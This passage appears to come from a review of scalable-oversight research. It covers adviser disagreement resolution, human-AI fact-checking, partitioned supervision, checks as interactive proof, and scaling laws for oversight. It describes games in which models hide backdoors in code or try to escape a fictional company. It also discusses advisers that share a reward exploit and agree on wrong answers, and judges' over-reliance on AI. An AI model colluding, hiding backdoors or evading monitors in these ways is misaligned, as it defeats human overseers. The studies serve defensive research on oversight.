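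The test used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start. Judges were correct 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 49.2% after debate and 57.0% after reading two independent advisers. The benefit depended on the judge. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Capable judges seem to learn something from hearing advisers argue against each other that they don't learn when the advisers reach agreement.

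The method helps weak judges mostly by getting the advisers to agree, so that the judge rarely has to choose between answers. The advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both advisers settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge almost never noticed. Always following the better adviser's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the whole procedure, though a judge may not know which adviser is better.

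The method also assumes that the advisers honestly look for the right answer. Two models that had learned to exploit a reward in the same way would have no disagreement to resolve. If only one had learned the exploit, the outcome would depend on which model conceded to the other, because the judge accepts nearly anything they agree on.

### Combining human and AI ratings

Some judgements do not need a person. Jain and colleagues had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual accuracy. The AI searched the web and assessed each sentence 50 times. Its rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of assessments that gave that verdict. People rated the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or less, and the AI rated the rest.

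| Who rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a majority of people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quoted evidence | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 71.3% of the time. These sentences make up 14.6% of the total, so handing them to people raises overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points (0.146 × 10.8). People were less accurate than the AI overall, so the combination gains only because they were more accurate where the AI was unsure. The experimenters picked the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

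They also tested which parts of the AI's work to show people. On difficult sentences that the AI had rated correctly, seeing search results and quoted evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On those it had rated wrongly, accuracy did not change significantly (61.5% and 64.0%). Adding the AI's explanations and verdicts raised accuracy to 84–86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. This *over-reliance* cancelled the overall benefit. Showing people two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt.

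By a later round, evidence no longer helped. People had practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing verdicts, explanations and confidence together made raters worse than no help at all. Practice may also explain part of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%, because Jain and colleagues collected the ratings with evidence later than the unaided ones, partly from the same people. A developer who finds a helpful display would therefore have to keep testing it as the raters and the AI improve.

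### Specialists who can only rule answers out

On some problems nobody can confirm the right answer, even with help, but an expert can sometimes rule out wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a system's accuracy from judgments of this kind.

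Each question has K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. The program picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says no, that rules out one option. Let q be the share of these questions on which the system avoids the option ruled out. Then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the system avoids the rejected one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%, because a system that is wrong on 30% of questions will pick the rejected option on a third of those, or 10% of the total.

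A rejection carries less information than a correct answer. If A is the system's accuracy, matching the precision of one ordinary label takes

1 + (K − 2)/A

rejections. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9. With 16 options and 20% accuracy it is 71. Yin and colleagues met almost this second case when a language model sorted Japanese company reports into 16 industries. Ordinary labels put its accuracy at 21.7% and rejections put it at 26.6%, with about twice the uncertainty. On medical abstracts the two estimates were closer, at 70.4% and 68.8%.

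The same score can guide training. Yin and colleagues used it to choose between automatically generated *workflows* (arrangements of prompts and model calls). On three benchmarks, the selected workflows did better than ones designed by hand. But no specialists took part, since a program created the rejections from known answers. Real specialists would sometimes be wrong or disagree about the boundaries of their fields. The method also requires a fixed list of options, so it may not suit open-ended work, although Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers looking for a software fault could each rule out their own component.

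### Many small checks or one large one

A reviewer can divide a problem into checks small enough to carry out reliably, rather than dividing it by expertise. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when several small checks are better than one large one. The reviewer accepts a claim only if it passes every check, so adding checks lowers the chance of accepting a false claim but raises the chance of rejecting a true one.

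Suppose one entry in 20 of a long conference schedule has a conflict, and a reviewer checks entries at random but misjudges 1% of them. A faulty schedule passes each check with a probability of at most 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96. The reviewer needs 74 checks to bring its chance of acceptance below 5%, but a perfect schedule would then pass them all only about 48% of the time (0.99⁷⁴). If each check instead exposed a false claim half the time, five would be enough, and a true claim would pass them all about 95% of the time. Some mathematical claims have tests this powerful. For example, a short random calculation can detect an error in the product of two large matrices at least half the time.

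The theory holds regardless of the arguments the model produces in its defence, because only passed checks count as evidence. But applying it requires knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim, and for most work nobody knows this. Zhang and colleagues ran no experiment with people, but they cite earlier ones in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

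### How oversight changes with the capability gap

All these aids have to work when the system is more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success changes as the gap grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. From the results they gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is

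1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbots. They used the lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's *general* rating were 400 points above the overseer's. In chess, a 400-point gap means the weaker player scores about 9%.

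| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | 9.4% |

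In Debate, the judge gains almost nothing from the arguments, since the estimate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Debate looks much the safest only because of that baseline. More encouragingly, better judges won more often, while more capable debaters did not, presumably because improvements on the two sides cancel out. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer. Stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no harder to detect.

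These estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so their chances of success multiply. Suppose ability helps both sides equally and the overseer has a 300-point advantage against an opponent of the same general ability. If the overseer faces a 400-point gap in one step, it is effectively 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. In two steps of 200 points, it is 100 points ahead each time and wins both 64% × 64%, or 41%, of the time. With four steps, the total falls to 33%. If the game gives the overseer no advantage, one step is best, at 9%.

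The exact percentages deserve little weight. Engels and colleagues played only single steps and calculated the rest from the fitted lines. They assumed that stages fail independently, but a model that learned a flaw from its overseer could pass it on to every later stage. The opponents were also instructed to deceive, and a model that learned deception in training might behave differently. The games do show that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task, so a developer can't assume that an overseer that judges debates well would also find a backdoor.

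### From quizzes and games to long tasks

Researchers choose short questions with known answers so they can tell whether a verdict was right. Jain and colleagues checked single sentences partly because reliable labels for whole responses were harder to obtain. As a result, studies tend to leave out the work that people most need help judging. Kenton and colleagues say that debate should eventually cover tasks such as judging the logs of coding agents, but their own evidence comes from mathematics. The questions used by Carro and colleagues were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because answering them took many steps.

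Long agentic work differs from the quizzes in at least three ways that affect these results. First, little of it is wrong, whereas a quarter to a half of the quiz answers were typically incorrect. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful, and a judge helped by a critic correctly classifies 90% of the harmful actions and 90% of the harmless ones. The judge catches 9 harmful actions and raises 99 false alarms. A critic trained as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment would make this worse because it is rewarded for objecting, so it would object to the 990 harmless actions too. People who saw mostly false alarms might soon stop reading them, much as users of coding agents approve nearly every request.

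Evidence is also harder to check in a long task. A judge can test a critic's claim that a program fails on a particular input by working through that input, but a claim that forty changes together weaken a system's security may take days to confirm. In Backdoor Code, the overseer had to inspect only one program, whereas real attacks can span many files. Elasky and colleagues found that the weak judges they tested stopped verifying even on short problems. A judge that cannot verify the evidence has to decide whom to believe, and debaters can then win by sounding convincing.

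Finally, an agent's actions depend on one another and on events that the judge may not see. A critic needs the full record to point to a harmful step, and it may also need to run the code or query the affected system. Engels and colleagues' Wargames come closest to this kind of task, but a narrator model decided what happened, so a plan could succeed without the AI having to carry it out. The results apply most directly to parts of a long task that resemble the tests, such as checking whether one function is correct or whether a source supports a sentence in a report. None of these experiments gives a success rate for judging a whole project.
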